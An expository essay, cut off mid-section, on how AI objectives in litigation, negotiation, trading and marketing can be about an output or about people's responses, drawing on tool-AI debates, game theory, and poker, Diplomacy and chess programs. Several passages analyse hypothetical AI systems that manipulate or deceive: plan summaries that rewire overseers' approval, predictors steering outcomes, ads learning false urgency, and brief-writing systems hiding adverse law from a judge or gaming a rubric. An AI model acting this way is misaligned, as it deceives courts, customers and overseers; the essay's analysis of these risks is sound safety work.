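# AI objectives in adversarial and competitive tasks: litigation, negotiation, trading and marketing

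## Objectives about an output and objectives about the world

An AI system's objective is the standard its program or training uses to score what it does. A spam filter, for example, scores well when it sorts messages correctly. In litigation, negotiation, trading and marketing, the standard is harder to define because the value of the work depends on how other people respond to it. The value of a brief, a lawyer's written argument to a court, depends on what the judge does after reading it. An offer is valuable if the other side accepts it or responds with a better one. A large order to buy shares can push up the price the buyer pays, and an advertisement fails if nobody acts on it. The judge, the other side, the other traders and the customers are counterparts, meaning actors whose responses affect the output's value.

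Adversarial and competitive tasks are awkward for people who design AI systems with safety in mind. Many of them would like systems that produce good text or analysis and have no stake in the outcome, because a system with a stake has a reason to mislead anyone who might obstruct it. But clients pay an advocate or a negotiator for the outcome. The debate over whether AI can be useful without such a stake goes back at least to a 2012 proposal.

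### Karnofsky's tool

The proposal comes from Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). Karnofsky was then co-executive director of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and the Singularity Institute was a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. As Karnofsky understood the institute's view, a very capable AI would be an agent that reshaped the world to score as high as possible on a utility function, which is a numerical ranking of outcomes. Safety would then depend on getting the function right. Karnofsky objected that this view ignored the kind of AI people already used every day.

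Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores several routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore the advice. Karnofsky called such a program a tool and contrasted it with an agent. Both calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. The agent then carries out A, while the tool summarises the calculation for the user, including what A is, what it would probably cause along the way and which other actions scored well. Programmers can choose to build a tool wherever they can separate the calculation from what follows it, which Karnofsky thought was possible with nearly all existing software.

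Karnofsky distinguished tools by their lack of goals because, in the view he was arguing against, the danger comes from an AI's goal. Lying to an operator helps a system only if the lie raises its score. Google Maps may misjudge the traffic, but it doesn't score higher when the driver turns left, so its mistakes aren't biased towards getting the driver to turn left. He conceded that one can fit a utility function to any set of actions, including a map program's, but claimed that no such function drives the program.

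In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute reclassified the proposal as a "non-self-modifying planning Oracle", an oracle being an AI that only answers questions. Stuart Armstrong's reply, *Tools versus agents* (2012), focused on how the system would summarize its plans. A powerful system's best plan would be a long string of obscure steps, so the people choosing among plans would depend almost wholly on the system's summaries, and the system would need some standard for a good summary. If the standard is that people will later agree the summary was good, a plan that rewires people's minds until they agree scores very well. Armstrong concluded that the same problem arises whenever a system judges its answer by a human reaction to it. Gwern later argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools tend to turn into agents, while Eric Drexler's 2019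 report for the Future of Humanity Institute treats agents as one class of product among many AI services.

The weakness of Karnofsky's scheme for competitive work is that P, the quantity the system scores, can be anything. "Find the letter that would get the most tenants to sign" is a valid first instruction for a tool, because the scheme distinguishes tools from agents only by whether they execute the action. This hardly matters for a map, since displaying a route is separate from driving it. With a legal brief, the text is the action and the judge carries it out by reading it, so producing the output is nearly the same as executing it. A lawyer who reviews the draft before filing restores some separation, though the search may already have selected that draft for its likely effect on the judge.

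### The two kinds of objective

So we need a second distinction, based on what the score measures. Suppose a prospective tenant who reads only English is given a page of a lease written in Portuguese. "Translate this page accurately" is an output-directed objective, which scores the output by its own properties, such as accuracy or craft, rather than by its effects. A bilingual checker can mark the translation by comparing the two pages, without knowing what the tenant did. "Make the reader sign" is a world-directed objective, which scores the output by the state of the world that results from it.

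The objectives of translating a lease accurately and getting it signed can conflict over a single clause. Suppose the lease charges three months' rent for leaving early. An accurate translation must be as blunt in English as the original is in Portuguese. But a score that counts signatures goes up if the English version of that clause is vague, whether or not anyone wanted a misleading translation.

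Let x be the output, s the material it works from and r the counterpart's response. An output-directed objective has the form q(x, s), a quality score that does not depend on r. A world-directed objective has the form E[u(r) | x], where u(r) is the value of the response and the expectation is over the responses x could receive. An objective that uses an estimate of how likely the tenant is to sign, instead of the real signature, is still world-directed because it estimates the tenant's behaviour.

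These labels are descriptive and have no established theory behind them. They describe what a system scores, whereas the closest published terms describe how a system computes. In *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* (2021), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes distinguished "within-universe" from "4th-wall-breaking" processing. Processing is within-universe if no step in the algorithm becomes more likely because of anticipated effects that run through the outside world. Effects that stay inside the algorithm would occur even if the computer ran, encrypted, in a sealed bunker at the bottom of the ocean. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* similarly calls an oracle "consequence-blind" if it has no incentive to manipulate the world through its answers, and "consequence-aware" otherwise. According to the paper, several different policies can do equally well on the same historical training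 data. A good training score therefore does not show which kind of oracle the developers have.

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) defines an agent as a system that would change how it chooses if it learned that its choices had different effects from the ones it had assumed. This definition suggests a practical test for whether a system's objective is about the world or only about its output. Suppose tenants began to find blunt clauses reassuring and so signed more readily. A translator working for signatures would then make its English blunter, while one working for accuracy would not change its translation.

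### Searching by consequences, and an oracle that does not

Forum discussions of tool AI arrived at a definition of an agent as a process that searches for an output based on the modelled consequences of that output. The definition doesn't require motors, a bank account or any other power to act, so a program that only prints text can meet it. If the program rates each candidate essay by how much settlement of Venus would result from people reading it, it is steering events on Venus through its readers.

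Joseph Carlsmith drew much the same line in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). A system that can only answer questions may count as an agentic planner. A language model that continues the words "The following is a statement of an excellent business plan" with a plan does not count unless it selects its outputs to promote objectives of its own. Carlsmith noted that it may not be clear from the text whether the model is doing this.

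Byrnes described the opposite design in October 2019, in a comment on Rohin Shah's essay *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*. Shah had argued that rational choice theory does not imply that even a superintelligent system must pursue goals, although economic efficiency would probably push developers towards systems that do. Byrnes proposed adding a "non-consequentialist oracle" to Shah's list of alternatives. Such an oracle takes a question, searches its model of the world for a fixed number of steps and gives its best guess, without ever modelling the effects of its answer. Byrnes reasoned that it could never deceive or manipulate, because both require modelling those effects.

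He also said that how to build such a thing was an open question. A commenter on his earlier post, *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, had agreed that an oracle with no idea of its own place in the world would probably be safe, but objected that nobody knows how to build one. Byrnes later became less enthusiastic. He came to think that prediction alone would not produce general intelligence and that developers would need reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for what it does.

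### Why competitive work is the hard case

A translation can be checked against its original, which doesn't depend on the tenant, but a brief has no original. A checker can confirm that the brief's citations are real and its quotations exact, yet the brief may still leave the judge's view unchanged, in which case the client has paid for nothing. "The best brief" can mean several things, but few clients would accept a definition that allows the best brief to persuade nobody. Few would accept a definition of "the best offer" that allows an offer the other side will certainly refuse.

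A commenter on Armstrong's *Tools versus agents* described the difficulty using Karnofsky's parameter P. If P includes how people will respond when they see the plan, the system scores each plan partly by the consequences of producing it, and so selects plans for their effect. If P excludes people's responses, the designer loses the most natural measure of a good plan and must find another. According to the discussion, considering people's responses also has a benefit. A system that considers whether its operators would accept a plan may have a reason to mislead them, but it also has less reason to propose something monstrous, since they would reject it.

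A developer can instead score a draft on craft, without predicting how a particular judge will respond. Lawyers expect a good brief to lead with its strongest argument, deal with the adverse case, and not overstate the facts. The profession holds many of these standards because generations of lawyers have seen what works on judges, so an output-directed craft score still draws on knowledge of how past judges responded. Whether that knowledge is enough depends on how closely today's counterpart resembles earlier ones and whether the counterpart adapts.

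### Four ways of taking a counterpart into account

A system might do any of four things about the people on the other side, and it can do any one of them without doing all the others. Part of the confusion in this area comes from failing to distinguish them.

It may know facts about them. A drafting system can know that a judge reads a certain statute narrowly, or that the court limits briefs to thirty pages, just as a translator can know that the tenant has never rented before and will not recognise a technical term. Such knowledge can include forecasts. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes honestly predicting what agents will do, and what actions will cause, from making predictions in order to influence outcomes. Its predictor may even forecast the effects of its own answers. This requirement is looser than Byrnes's,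 whose oracle must not model those effects at all, and the difference matters a good deal for a system that writes for a judge.

A system goes further than knowing its counterpart when it uses a response model, a prediction of what the counterpart will do given a particular output, to choose what to output. It might write ten drafts of a motion, estimate the chance that the judge grants each one, and file the draft with the highest estimate. In the notation above, a system that knows the counterpart has an estimate of r for each x, and one that chooses by response also picks the x with the best estimated r. Developers can build such a system from a language model that has never been rewarded for persuading anyone, by adding a loop that ranks its drafts.

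Training on responses happens earlier, during development. An outcome-trained system learns from a reward that measures or predicts counterparts' responses, such as clicks, sales, accepted offers or favourable rulings, whereas an imitation-trained system learns to reproduce examples of good work. The outcome-trained system may end up with no explicit model of those responses. Byrnes gives the example of a robot that moves at random, receives a reward and repeats the move. The robot predicts nothing, but he classes its processing as 4th-wall-breaking because the move's effects in the world made the move more likely. An advertising model can learn to create false urgency in the same way, without forecasting a customer's reaction.

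Training a model to imitate text may not fully keep out objectives about the world. *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety* (Byrnes, 2019) argues that when the data are fixed in advance, each correction makes the model more likely to have guessed an existing piece of text, so training does not tend to reward a scheme for bringing about easier text later. Byrnes afterwards added a note that he was less confident of this. But advocates write to win, so a model that reproduces their briefs reproduces choices they made to influence readers, and Bengio and colleagues think it plausible that a system trained to imitate what people write will imitate their drives as well. Developers also usually go on to train chat models on people's ratings of their answers, which, as Bengio and colleagues point out, rewards outputs for their effect on the person rating them.

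Finally, a system can act over time to change its counterpart. A litigation system does this if it argues a small case this year to make a judge more receptive to a large one next year, but not if it only picks the best draft for the judge as she is. A seller's system does it if it spends months teaching customers to distrust a rival. This usually requires a long horizon and repeated contact, but influence can also build up without a plan. *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* gives an example in which people secretly watch a learning algorithm's guesses about share prices. They buy when it predicts a rise, which makes the price rise, and do nothing when it predicts a fall. Its forecasts of a rise keep coming true while its forecasts of a fall often fail, so it gradually stops forecasting falls. The algorithm is then moving the market, though it was trained only to predict it.

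Byrnes had also conjectured, in *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions* (2019), that a pure predictor might start to choose its answers for their later effects. For example, a predictor that must name a promising material for solar cells, and will then receive articles about whichever material it names, might name hematite rather than pyrite because the articles on hematite are easier to predict. A commenter replied that a predictor with consistent probabilities would not reason this way, and that the machine-learning systems of the time did not seem to. Byrnes agreed that this reasoning would be a logical mistake, but maintained that a system relying on rules of thumb could still make it.

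Nobody disputes that a system doing competitive work needs facts about its counterparts. The open question is whether those facts and an output-directed objective are enough to do the work well, or whether the system must also choose its outputs by the responses they will draw. If it must, it is also an open question whether choosing outputs this way brings with it training on responses and an interest in changing the people who give them.

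## When an opponent's response can be left out of the calculation

In some contests, a player can do well without predicting the opponent. John von Neumann identified these contests in 1928. Programs that play poker, chess and the board game Diplomacy have since shown how widely his result applies and what a player gives up by relying on it.

### A strategy that holds against anyone

In a contest, the payoff u(x, r) usually depends on both the output x and the opponent's response r. A best response to r is the x that maximizes u(x, r). A player who doesn't know r in advance needs a response model, which estimates how likely each response is, to choose the x with the highest expected payoff.

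A player can choose a security strategy without estimating how the opponent will respond. The player finds the lowest expected payoff each strategy could yield against any response, then picks the strategy for which that payoff is highest. This strategy often chooses at random among several outputs, because an opponent can prepare for a fixed choice.

Von Neumann's minimax theorem covers finite games between two players in which one player's gain is exactly the other's loss (zero-sum games). Let p be the player's lottery over outputs, q the opponent's lottery over responses, and u(p, q) the player's expected payoff. Then there is a number v, the value of the game, such that

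max over p of min over q of u(p, q) = min over q of max over p of u(p, q) = v.

The left side is the highest payoff the player can guarantee, and the right side is the lowest payoff the opponent can hold the player to. Because the two are equal, a player with a security strategy can expect at least v against any opponent, but no more than v if the opponent also plays securely. A strategy's exploitability is how far its worst-case payoff falls below v, so a security strategy has an exploitability of zero.

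In these games, a pair of security strategies is also a Nash equilibrium, meaning that each player's strategy is a best response to the other's. Programmers who want a security strategy therefore usually look for an equilibrium.

### Two arguments and one defendant

Suppose a plaintiff must choose which of two arguments, A or B, to lead with. The defendant has time to prepare thoroughly against only one and must choose before seeing the brief. The plaintiff's chances of winning are as follows.

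| | Defendant prepares against A | Defendant prepares against B |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff leads with A | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Plaintiff leads with B | 0.6 | 0.4 |

A plaintiff who always leads with A may have only a 0.3 chance of winning, and one who always leads with B may have only a 0.4 chance. If the plaintiff leads with A with probability p, the chance of winning is 0.6 − 0.3p when the defendant prepares against A and 0.4 + 0.3p when the defendant prepares against B. Both equal 0.5 at p = 1/3, so a plaintiff who leads with A one time in three has a 0.5 chance whatever the defendant does. The defendant can keep the plaintiff's chance from exceeding 0.5 by preparing against each argument half the time, so v = 0.5. The plaintiff can safely publish these odds but must keep the draw itself secret, because a defendant who learned it in time would prepare against the chosen argument.

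Suppose the plaintiff's lawyers know that this defendant prepares against A 80% of the time. Leading with A then wins 38% of the time, and leading with B wins 56% (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4). Always leading with B is the best response, and it raises the plaintiff's chance of winning by six percentage points over the security strategy. But if the defendant notices and switches to preparing against B, that chance drops to 40%.

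Whether the six points are worth the risk depends on how likely the switch is. If s is the probability that the defendant has switched, always leading with B wins with probability 0.56 − 0.16s, which is above 0.5 only when s is below 0.375. The lawyers need to know whether the defendant's habit will last, but they don't need a precise figure for it, because B is the better lead whenever the defendant prepares against A more than half the time.

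The security strategy wins exactly half the time against this lopsided defendant, so it gains nothing from the defendant's bad habit, but it does gain from outright blunders. If a careless defendant prepared against neither argument, raising the plaintiff's chances to 0.8 with A and 0.7 with B, the same lottery would win 73% of the time.

This calculation doesn't use the defendant's habits, but it does depend on a model of the judge. The four numbers in the table estimate how a judge will rule after reading one argument and hearing the answer to it. If those estimates are wrong, the guarantee is wrong too. Suppose the true chance with B against B is 0.3 instead of 0.4. The lottery that seemed to guarantee a 50% chance of winning then wins only 43% of the time against a defendant who prepares against B.

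The plaintiff can prepare for the worst the defendant might do, but can't treat the judge the same way. A judge can rule for the other side after any brief, so every brief has a worst case of zero, and comparing worst cases can't rank them. Somebody has to predict the judge's ruling, because it determines what each combination of moves is worth, as the rules do in poker and chess.

A security strategy also remains world-directed, since it scores a brief by the chance of winning the case. The calculation covers every response the defendant might make and can leave out only information about which one this particular defendant favours, so a developer could compute the lottery before knowing who the defendant was.

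### Two-player games

Two-player poker meets von Neumann's conditions, and lotteries matter greatly in it because an opponent soon stops calling a player who bets only on strong hands. Most strong poker programs rely on counterfactual regret minimisation, which dates from 2007. The program starts by playing randomly against itself. After each hand, it works out how much better or worse each alternative action would have done and adds the difference to a running total for that action, called its regret. It then plays actions with high totals more often. In a two-player zero-sum game, the average of all the strategies it has used converges to an equilibrium. According to the short history in *SpinGPT* (2025), the program Cepheus used this approach in 2015 to compute a near-perfect equilibrium for limit hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes.

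Such programs don't look for an opponent's weaknesses. Brown and Sandholm (2019) observed that the superhuman programs for checkers, chess, Go and two-player poker all came from attempts to approximate an equilibrium, and gave two reasons for avoiding exploitation. A player who leaves the equilibrium to punish a habit usually becomes open to punishment, as the plaintiff does by always leading with B. Outside small games, the known methods for learning an opponent's habits also needed far more hands than a human would.

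But the guarantee holds only for an exact equilibrium, which programs for large games can only approximate. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, a program that learned a two-player version of Diplomacy entirely by playing against itself. It averaged 78%, after a correction for luck, over 26 games against top human players, who could practise against it first. The researchers then held DORA fixed and trained a second program solely to beat it, which won 90.5% of its games. DORA was better than the best humans but still easy to exploit for an opponent with unlimited practice. A law firm that could run a rival's drafting system thousands of times would have a similar advantage.

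Human players can find such gaps too. Brown and Sandholm mention that people learned to beat the programs that had defeated top players at the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II. They suggest this happened because the programs' training methods did not guarantee an equilibrium.

An equilibrium player also passes up easy wins against weak opponents. Obscuro is a superhuman program for Fog of War chess, in which players can't see the whole board. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) describes a position in which Obscuro chose a tactic that wins at once at least half the time and otherwise leaves it well behind in material. The tactic is probably the best move against a perfect opponent, but a slower endgame would probably beat a weak one with less risk. Obscuro is designed not to model its opponent, so, according to the paper, it may do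 worse against weak players than a program built to exploit them.

Researchers have tried to recover some of those wins without giving up too much safety. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) measured both the gains and the loss of safety in Leduc hold'em, a miniature form of poker, against an opponent that never bets in the first round and always bets or calls in the second. The adaptive player could not return to a completely unexploitable strategy because it had only two stock strategies to build from. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) presents an agent that reads the history of many hands and learned to exploit flawed opponents while staying robust against equilibrium players, though again only in miniature poker.

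Language models have made this kind of adaptation easier to test in the full game, since they can read a long record of past hands as text. In *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), models played two-player no-limit hold'em in runs of 100 hands. They received the full history of the run, including the cards each player had held, and were told to play the equilibrium strategy by default and depart from it only to exploit an opponent's tendencies. Older computer poker contests mostly treated each hand as independent, whereas this format also tests how well a model predicts its opponent.

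### More players and shared interests

In a two-player zero-sum game, an opponent who departs from the equilibrium can't hurt a player who sticks to it, because the player loses only what the opponent gains, and the opponent can't gain by departing. This reasoning fails with a third player, because one opponent's mistake can shift money from the equilibrium player to the other opponent. Facebook AI's *Pluribus first AI to beat pros in 6 player poker* notes that a player can lose even while playing an exact equilibrium strategy.

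Facebook AI and Brown and Sandholm both use the Lemonade Stand Game as an example. Several sellers simultaneously pick spots on a ring, and each wants to be as far as possible from the others. Equal spacing is an equilibrium wherever the pattern sits on the ring, so there are infinitely many equilibria. If each seller independently works out one of them and picks a spot from it, the spots will probably be unevenly spaced, which means the sellers are not in equilibrium even though each followed an equilibrium strategy. A player could still prepare for the worst that all the others might do together, but at a poker table this means assuming that everyone else is colluding, and the resulting guarantee may be of little use.

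Even with only two players, a security strategy can earn less than predicting the other player's choice if their interests partly coincide. Suppose two manufacturers each choose between two plug designs, and each earns 1 if the designs match and nothing if they don't. A manufacturer that tosses a coin guarantees itself an expected 0.5, and no strategy guarantees more. One that correctly predicts the other's choice earns 1, and the other firm benefits from being predictable. A security strategy treats a possible partner as an enemy, so it is also a poor guide to bargaining, where the worst case is usually no deal. Lawsuits involve some shared interest too, since both sides save money by settling.

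Six-player poker leaves little room for cooperation. Pluribus, the program that Brown and Sandholm built for it, learned a basic strategy by playing copies of itself, without data from human games. This took eight days on one 64-core server and would have cost about $144 at cloud prices. During play, Pluribus searched for improvements by assuming that any player might continue in one of four ways: with the basic strategy, or with a version of it that favored folding, calling or raising. An unbalanced plan would do badly against at least one of these, so the search tended to reject it. Pluribus thus took possible responses into account, but it learned nothing about the people at the table and did not adapt its strategy to them.

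Thirteen professionals, who had each won more than $1 million at poker, took turns playing against Pluribus, five at a time, over 10,000 hands. Pluribus won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand (the big blind is a forced bet that sets the stakes), with a standard error of 25. Brown and Sandholm calculated this figure using AIVAT, a statistical method that removes much of the effect of luck. *Playing the Player* (2025) points out that Pluribus finished with a net loss before the adjustment, and argues that AIVAT essentially measured how closely the program followed an ideal version of itself. This objection goes too far, because AIVAT is unbiased, and a poor baseline makes its estimate noisier without tilting it towards the program. Still, the adjusted margin is slightly under two standard errors. Pluribus also won a separate trial, in which two professionals each faced five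 copies of it, by 32 thousandths with a standard error of 15. Together the two trials are good evidence that a fixed strategy can beat experts at a six-player game, even though no theorem guarantees it.

### Diplomacy

In full Diplomacy this approach stops working. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player wins by holding 18. Everyone writes down orders at the same time. A unit can support another player's attack only if the support order exactly matches that player's move, so allies have to coordinate, though no agreement is binding. In the "no-press" version they can't talk and must infer each other's intentions from the moves.

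For their 2021 paper, Bakhtin and colleagues trained a seven-player version of DORA from scratch and played one copy against six copies of SearchBot, an earlier program that had learned from human games. Seven equally good players would average 14.3% of the points. DORA averaged 11.0%, while a single SearchBot among six DORAs scored 1.1%. So DORA was a strong opponent when most players were copies of it, but slightly below average among players that behaved like humans. DORAs from two separate training runs also did badly against each other: one copy among six of the other scored 7.5% or 3.2%, depending on which was outnumbered. Each run had apparently developed its own conventions, as in the Lemonade Stand Game. A program that started from human games and then improved through self-play scored 36.3% against six SearchBots.

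More computing power doesn't solve this problem. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, note that an agent trained from scratch in a game with free conversation would almost certainly not end up speaking English. Their remedy was to anchor self-play to human behaviour. They first trained a model τ to imitate human moves, and then gave each simulated player i the objective

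u_i(π) − λ · D(π_i ‖ τ_i),

where π is the set of all players' strategies, u_i is the player's expected score, and D (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the player's strategy departs from the imitation. A large λ produces a player who behaves much like a human, and a small λ one who mostly plays for points. Their program, Diplodocus, assumed that the players around it had a range of values of λ, and itself played with a low one.

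The researchers entered two versions of Diplodocus in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, with one program and six humans in each game. The two versions averaged 27% and 26%, while DORA averaged 13%. A fourth program, BRBot, which had learned a best response to the imitation model, averaged 23%. The standard errors were about four points, too large to tell whether Diplodocus was better than BRBot. In a larger set of games among programs, BRBot scored 18% and the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28% and 29%, with standard errors of one point. Predicting how people play helped, but treating the prediction as exact reduced the benefit. The researchers' explanation is that people make terrible moves less often than the imitation model does, so a program trained to beat the model is partly trained to exploit mistakes that people often don't make.

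Cicero extended the same approach to the full game, which includes conversation. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, describes a system with two main parts. The planner uses the board and the messages so far to predict what every player will do, then chooses the action that does best against those predictions. The dialogue model is a language model trained to imitate messages from about 40,000 human games. It writes each message to fit a pair of moves chosen by the planner, one for Cicero and one for the recipient. The recipient's move is the one that is best for Cicero among those the recipient is reasonably likely to make. Filters then discard messages that are nonsensical, inconsistent with the plan or strategically poor. The planner therefore decides what each message should try to achieve, based on its predictions of how people will act.

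Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league, sent 5,277 messages, and scored more than double the human average, which put it in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. How much its messages contributed to this success is less clear. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) confirmed that Cicero wins most games but concluded that humans were still better at communication and persuasion. A case study in *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) tests persuasion directly. A language model plays France, which every other power is attacking, and has to persuade them to improve relations. Because the model's goal is to change the other players' attitudes, it can't use a security strategy to decide what to write.

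### Chess at odds

Even in chess, a two-player zero-sum game with fixed rules, a player can't always ignore how the opponent is likely to respond. The security strategy, which picks the option with the best worst case, gives no guidance when every option loses. In odds chess, the stronger player starts without one of their pieces. If that piece is the queen, they will lose to perfect play whatever they do, so all their moves have the same worst case, and they can tell good moves from bad only by predicting the opponent's mistakes. A lawyer with a weak case may be in much the same position if every available argument fails against the right reply.

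Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that learned chess through self-play, has gone furthest here. *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) introduced a setting called contempt. The user enters the difference between the two players' Elo ratings, a standard measure of playing strength, and the engine adjusts its estimates of a win, draw or loss accordingly. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler found that this worked very well in odds games, where finding the best moves matters much less than keeping up the tension. The engine often has to make its position even worse, for example by giving up more pawns, to create winning chances.

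The developers then trained a network for these games. Marcogio9 (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*, explains that Leela played the training games against an engine that emulated strong human play. In an unofficial 18-game match against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, the new network started each game without one of its knights. It won 14 games, drew two and lost two.

*Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) gives the clearest measurement of what the model of human error contributes. A chess engine explores possible continuations, and it explores a move more often if the move turns out well for the side playing it. The deeper it searches, the better the replies it predicts from its opponent. Joshi changed only the opponent's half of the search. After a set number of visits to a position where the opponent is to move, the engine freezes the proportions in which it has been exploring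 the replies. It then keeps sampling replies in those proportions, however bad they prove to be. The engine's choice of its own moves still improves with deeper search. Joshi tested the standard and modified searches against a fixed opponent, with the engine playing without its queen.

| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with the opponent's replies frozen |
|---|---|---|
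| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With ordinary search, more computation eventually made the engine play worse, because the search assumed a much stronger opponent than the one the engine faced. When the opponent's replies were held fixed, more computation kept improving its play. Leela's odds-playing programs gained about 150 Elo points against people online after this change.

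By March 2026 the programs could give much larger odds in fast games. In Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), the grandmaster Larry Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 games against a version that gave up its queen for a knight. Masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at three minutes a side plus one second a move, and only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, finished with a winning score, 20 to 14. Leela often steered toward blocked positions, where its opponents struggled to make progress without giving back material. Kaufman expected its results to decline noticeably with every minute added to the clock, which is consistent with its wins depending on human error.

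## Litigation: what "the best brief" can mean

A litigator can prepare for the worst an opponent might do, as a poker program does, but someone still has to decide what makes a brief good for the judge who will read it. Suppose a warehouse company dismisses a worker, who then sues for discrimination. The company asks for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial because the important facts are undisputed, and wants an AI system to write the best brief. The system's developer can define "best" in at least five ways, which differ in whose reactions the system has to predict and whether it gains by influencing those reactions.

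### Five specifications

The developer can ask for a brief that resembles good briefs. An imitation-trained system then writes roughly what a competent employment lawyer would have written for this company. It models lawyers' habits without predicting the judge's response, and its score doesn't rise if the judge is more impressed. Deciding which briefs are good is the hard part. If the developer keeps only briefs that won, the selection favours briefs that influenced past judges. If the developer selects briefs by the prestige of their lawyers, the system copies those lawyers' faults. Woo, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *BRIEFME*, collected briefs from the US Supreme Court because they believed that only the most accomplished attorneys practise there. They then discarded the section headings that an automated grader had rated 3 or lower out of 5, about 43% of the total.

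A written rubric avoids copying those faults. It might award points for stating the legal rule correctly, supporting each factual claim from the record and addressing the other side's best argument. The grader compares the brief with the rubric, the law and the record. Because the score doesn't depend on anyone's reaction to the brief, the drafting system gains nothing by changing what any judge thinks.

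Rubrics miss things that experienced lawyers notice, so the developer might ask a senior litigator to read each draft and use the litigator's approval as the score. The system then gains from anything that raises the litigator's opinion of the draft, including confident phrasing that hides a gap. Armstrong saw the same problem in tools that summarise their own plans. The judge still plays no part in the score. If the litigator checks every citation and fact before scoring the draft, defects are harder to hide and the system has less incentive to hide them.

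The developer can also have the system maximise the predicted chance that this particular judge rules for the company. If y is the worker's reply and j is the judge, the system chooses the brief x that maximises

Σ over y of P(y | x) · P(win | x, y, j).

The first factor is a response model of the opponent and the second is a response model of the judge. In the earlier example of the two arguments, a lottery could replace only the first. This score directly rewards influence. The system might compare a draft that stresses the worker's attendance with one that stresses a clash with a supervisor, and keep whichever this judge seems more likely to accept. It would also prefer a misleading draft whenever it estimated that the judge wouldn't notice and the worker's lawyer wouldn't object.

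Finally, the developer can train the system on actual wins. This rewards influence on the judge, the opponent or a witness by any method that helps win, including methods the developer never considered, such as making the case too expensive for the other side to continue. The system may learn these methods without ever predicting anyone's reaction, as an advertising model can learn to create false urgency. Real cases provide this feedback slowly. A developer would need about 1,100 cases in each style to distinguish a style of brief that wins 56% of the time from one that wins 50%, at the usual levels of statistical confidence. Many developers would therefore train on a simulated court, or on a program that predicts wins from past cases, and the system would learn to influence that substitute.

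### Whether "best" means "most persuasive"

On a strict reading, resemblance and rubric scores are output-directed, while an expert's approval is world-directed because it is the expert's response to the brief. But some lawyers would say that no objective for a brief is really output-directed.

Their case starts from the fact that craft standards grew out of what persuades judges. Judges themselves explain good writing by its effect on them. Chief Justice John Roberts, quoted in Feldman's *Counting on Quality* (2016), said that judges may not see that a case is strong if the writing is bad. If judges began to prefer long briefs, teachers of legal writing would presumably start to recommend length. On this view, a rubric is an old response model averaged over many judges, and "best" means "most persuasive" even if the developer doesn't say so. The grader that Woo and colleagues used lends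 this some support. It often marked lawyers' headings down for lacking persuasive phrasing, a criterion that is hard to apply without imagining a reader.

Still, a standard's origin doesn't determine how a system uses it. Suppose the judge in the warehouse case favours companies that give to charity. A system that maximises this judge's predicted vote would mention the company's donations. A system working to a rubric would leave them out unless someone rewrote the rubric, because they have no bearing on discrimination. It could still exploit the rubric, for instance by adding a token rebuttal to earn the points for addressing the other side's arguments. That would produce a weak brief with a high score, but a careful reader could catch the problem, and the system would not have searched for the judge's weaknesses.

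Lawyers also owe the court a duty of candour, which forbids them to mislead the judge and can conflict with persuasion. As Tippett, Alexander and colleagues (2022) note in *Does Lawyering Matter?*, lawyers also have an ethical obligation to cite unfavourable controlling (binding) law. Suppose a binding decision favours the warehouse worker, and the worker's overstretched lawyer has missed it. The most persuasive brief might leave the decision out, but the best brief the company's lawyer may properly file cites it and explains why this case is different.

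One answer is that candour usually helps a lawyer's case. Justice John Paul Stevens considered honesty the most important quality of a brief, and Feldman reports that federal judges at every level warn that deception can cost a lawyer their trust. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg said she could trust briefs from the Solicitor General, who represents the federal government, even when she disagreed with them. But a lawyer's concern for reputation protects the court only if the deception is likely to be discovered and the lawyer expects to appear before the court again. The duty to disclose an adverse decision applies even when neither is true, and a system scoring predicted wins would have the most reason to omit the decision in those cases.

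A developer could combine the two standards by having the system choose the draft most likely to win from those that meet the duty of candour. This is probably closest to what clients hire lawyers to do. The objective is still world-directed, though it rules out some means. A checker can see from the text whether the brief cites a known adverse case, but will find it harder to judge emphasis. Tippett and colleagues quote textbook advice to cover unfavourable facts quickly and in less detail, which is a lawful way of directing a judge's attention. It's hard to say when this becomes misleading, and a system that searches hard for wins would tend to produce briefs close to the limit of what its checker allows. The developer might also try a path-specific objective, which would count only the influence that passes through the judge's understanding of the argument.

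### How far craft predicts winning

How much a client loses by settling for a well-crafted brief depends on how much craft affects results. Several researchers have measured the text of real briefs and compared those measurements with case outcomes.

On appeal, simple readability seems to matter little. Long and Christensen (2011), in *Does the Readability of Your Brief Affect Your Chance of Winning an Appeal?*, scored 882 briefs from the Supreme Court, the federal appeals courts and the state supreme courts with the Flesch Reading Ease formula:

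206.835 − 84.6 × (syllables per word) − 1.015 × (words per sentence).

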